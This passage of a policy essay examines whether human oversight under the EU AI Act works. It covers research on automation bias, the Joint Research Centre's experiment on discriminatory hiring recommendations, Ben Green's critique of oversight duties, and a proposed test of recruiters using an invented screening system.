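Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced readers did much better than the others but still misclassified more than half of the images. The experiment may overstate the problem in ordinary practice, because the readers had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row and had no list of the system's weaknesses. Because the readers were qualified but not informed, the experiment does not show what good instructions could achieve.

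Earlier experiments in flight simulators tested whether warnings help. They distinguished two kinds of mistake: following a wrong instruction from an automated aid, and missing a problem because the aid did not point it out. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) found that training about automation bias reduced the first kind but not the second. People working in pairs made both kinds as often as people working alone. *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (Mosier and colleagues, 2001) repeated the test with professional crews and found that neither the training nor on-screen reminders to verify the aid's information had an effect.

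These results cast doubt on whether Article 14's provision that overseers remain aware of automation bias will do much to prevent it. They also cast doubt on relying on a second person to confirm a biometric match, but this evidence is less direct because the pairs in the simulator worked together, while the Act requires separate checks. The experiments are more than 20 years old and used cockpit displays, so their results may not apply to a recruiter reading CVs.

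More specific warnings have worked better. In the earlier experiments on woodpeckers and medical questions, people accepted fewer of the system's mistakes when a warning appeared beside the answer it concerned. So for the recruitment system, a note on each rejected application with a career break is more likely to help than a training slide about automation bias. But the note would help only recruiters who can judge such applications well themselves.

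### Discrimination that a reviewer cannot see

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service. About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI. Some received recommendations from a discriminatory AI, and others from one that the researchers had programmed to be fair.

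The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Decisions made with the fair AI were less biased by gender, although the participants' own prejudices still influenced their decisions. In this experiment, correcting the system reduced discrimination more than having a person review its output. In later interviews, participants said they had put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override a recommendation.

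One reason may be that discrimination is hard to see in a single case. A recruiter using the invented system might handle applications from 40 suitable women and 40 suitable men in a year. The system would wrongly reject about eight of the women and four of the men. The recruiter would not know which rejections were wrong, and even someone who did could attribute a difference of four to chance. The provider can measure the gap because it tested the system on 800 suitable applicants.

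This is a good argument for requiring providers to report performance by group, but the manager who decides whether to buy the system or what changes to demand can make the best use of the figures. If a reviewer is the only safeguard against the performance gap between groups, most of the applicants it affects will stay rejected.

### Green's objection to oversight duties

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviews 41 such policies and argues that they can do harm. In his view, people are mostly unable to perform the oversight the policies expect of them, yet the policies give governments a reason to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms without fixing them, on the grounds that a person will correct the mistakes. The policies also let agencies and vendors shift blame to the people who operate the system.

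Chiodo, Müller and colleagues share the worry about blame in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025). They use Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system's failure and so allows the faulty system to stay in use. A recruiter who has a few seconds to approve each rejection could end up in this position, as could the reviewers of AI agents discussed in *The Oversight Fallacy*.

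Green's argument is stronger if the mere presence of an overseer reassures the public. Johann Laux, who studies human oversight, said on an Oxford Internet Institute podcast that, in empirical studies, people tend to trust an AI system more when told there is a human in the loop. He added that this trust is misplaced if the person is not effective. He named no study and gave no effect size, so his remark alone is weak evidence. If he is right, an employer that tells applicants "a recruiter reviews every decision" will gain some of their trust even if the recruiter never changes one.

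Green wrote about governments, and his criticism applies only partly to the AI Act. Besides oversight, the Act requires providers to manage risks and achieve appropriate accuracy. Under Article 14, oversight should address, in particular, risks that remain after the Act's other requirements have been applied. But the Act sets no minimum accuracy, so a provider could still use the reviewer to justify a high error rate.

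### Better roles, authority to stop and joint testing

One reply to Green is that overseers often fail because organisations give them a badly designed job. Chiodo and colleagues describe three ways to involve a person. In trivial monitoring, a recruiter can only approve the system's shortlist or stop the process. In an endpoint action, the system prepares several options and the recruiter makes the final choice. In an involved interaction, the recruiter and the system exchange information repeatedly. For example, the recruiter might set the criteria, see whom each one excludes and revise the criteria before the system continues.

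The researchers argue that the third arrangement has the greatest potential for safety, because the recruiter learns more about how the system reached its result. They warn that it also makes responsibility harder to assign when something goes wrong, and they criticise Article 14 for not distinguishing between such arrangements. Their argument is theoretical. Involving the recruiter more also takes more time, and a tired recruiter may accept suggestions without thinking.

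Another reply is to give overseers real authority to stop the system. The Act formally does this through the stop button in Article 14 and the authority, support and duty to suspend use in Article 26. Chiodo and colleagues cite an analysis by Sterz and colleagues (2024), in which effective oversight requires an adequate understanding of the system, the self-control to act on one's own judgment, the power to intervene, and intentions that match the purpose of the oversight. A stop button provides only the power to intervene. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment could reject any recommendation, but some had priorities that differed from those the law is meant to serve. Article 26 also leaves employers free to organise their own resources, so a recruiter with the authority to reverse 100 rejections a day may have time to read only ten.

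The most direct reply is to test the person and the system together. In the same podcast, Laux described an overseer who receives two sheets of paper explaining that bias and errors are bad, which lets the employer tick a box saying it has instructed the overseer. He said someone would have to test the overseer afterwards to find out whether the instructions work, though he acknowledged that this is slow and expensive. Green similarly proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to show that the algorithm is appropriate and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight, and then submit this justification to public review.

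An employer could run such a test on the invented recruitment system with 200 old applications from people whom experienced recruiters had judged suitable, divided at random into two sets of 100. Recruiters would read the first set without any recommendation and the second with the label "do not invite", mixed in with ordinary applications to hide the purpose of the test. If they rejected 20 from the first set and 50 from the second, the false label would have raised the rejection rate by about 30 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 17 to 43.

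Reading the first set without labels matters because recruiters also make mistakes on their own, and a warning about the system would not correct those. The employer could then repeat the test with the career-break notes switched on. If the gap stayed near 30 points, the employer could hide the system's recommendation until the recruiter had recorded a decision, or stop the system from recommending rejections.
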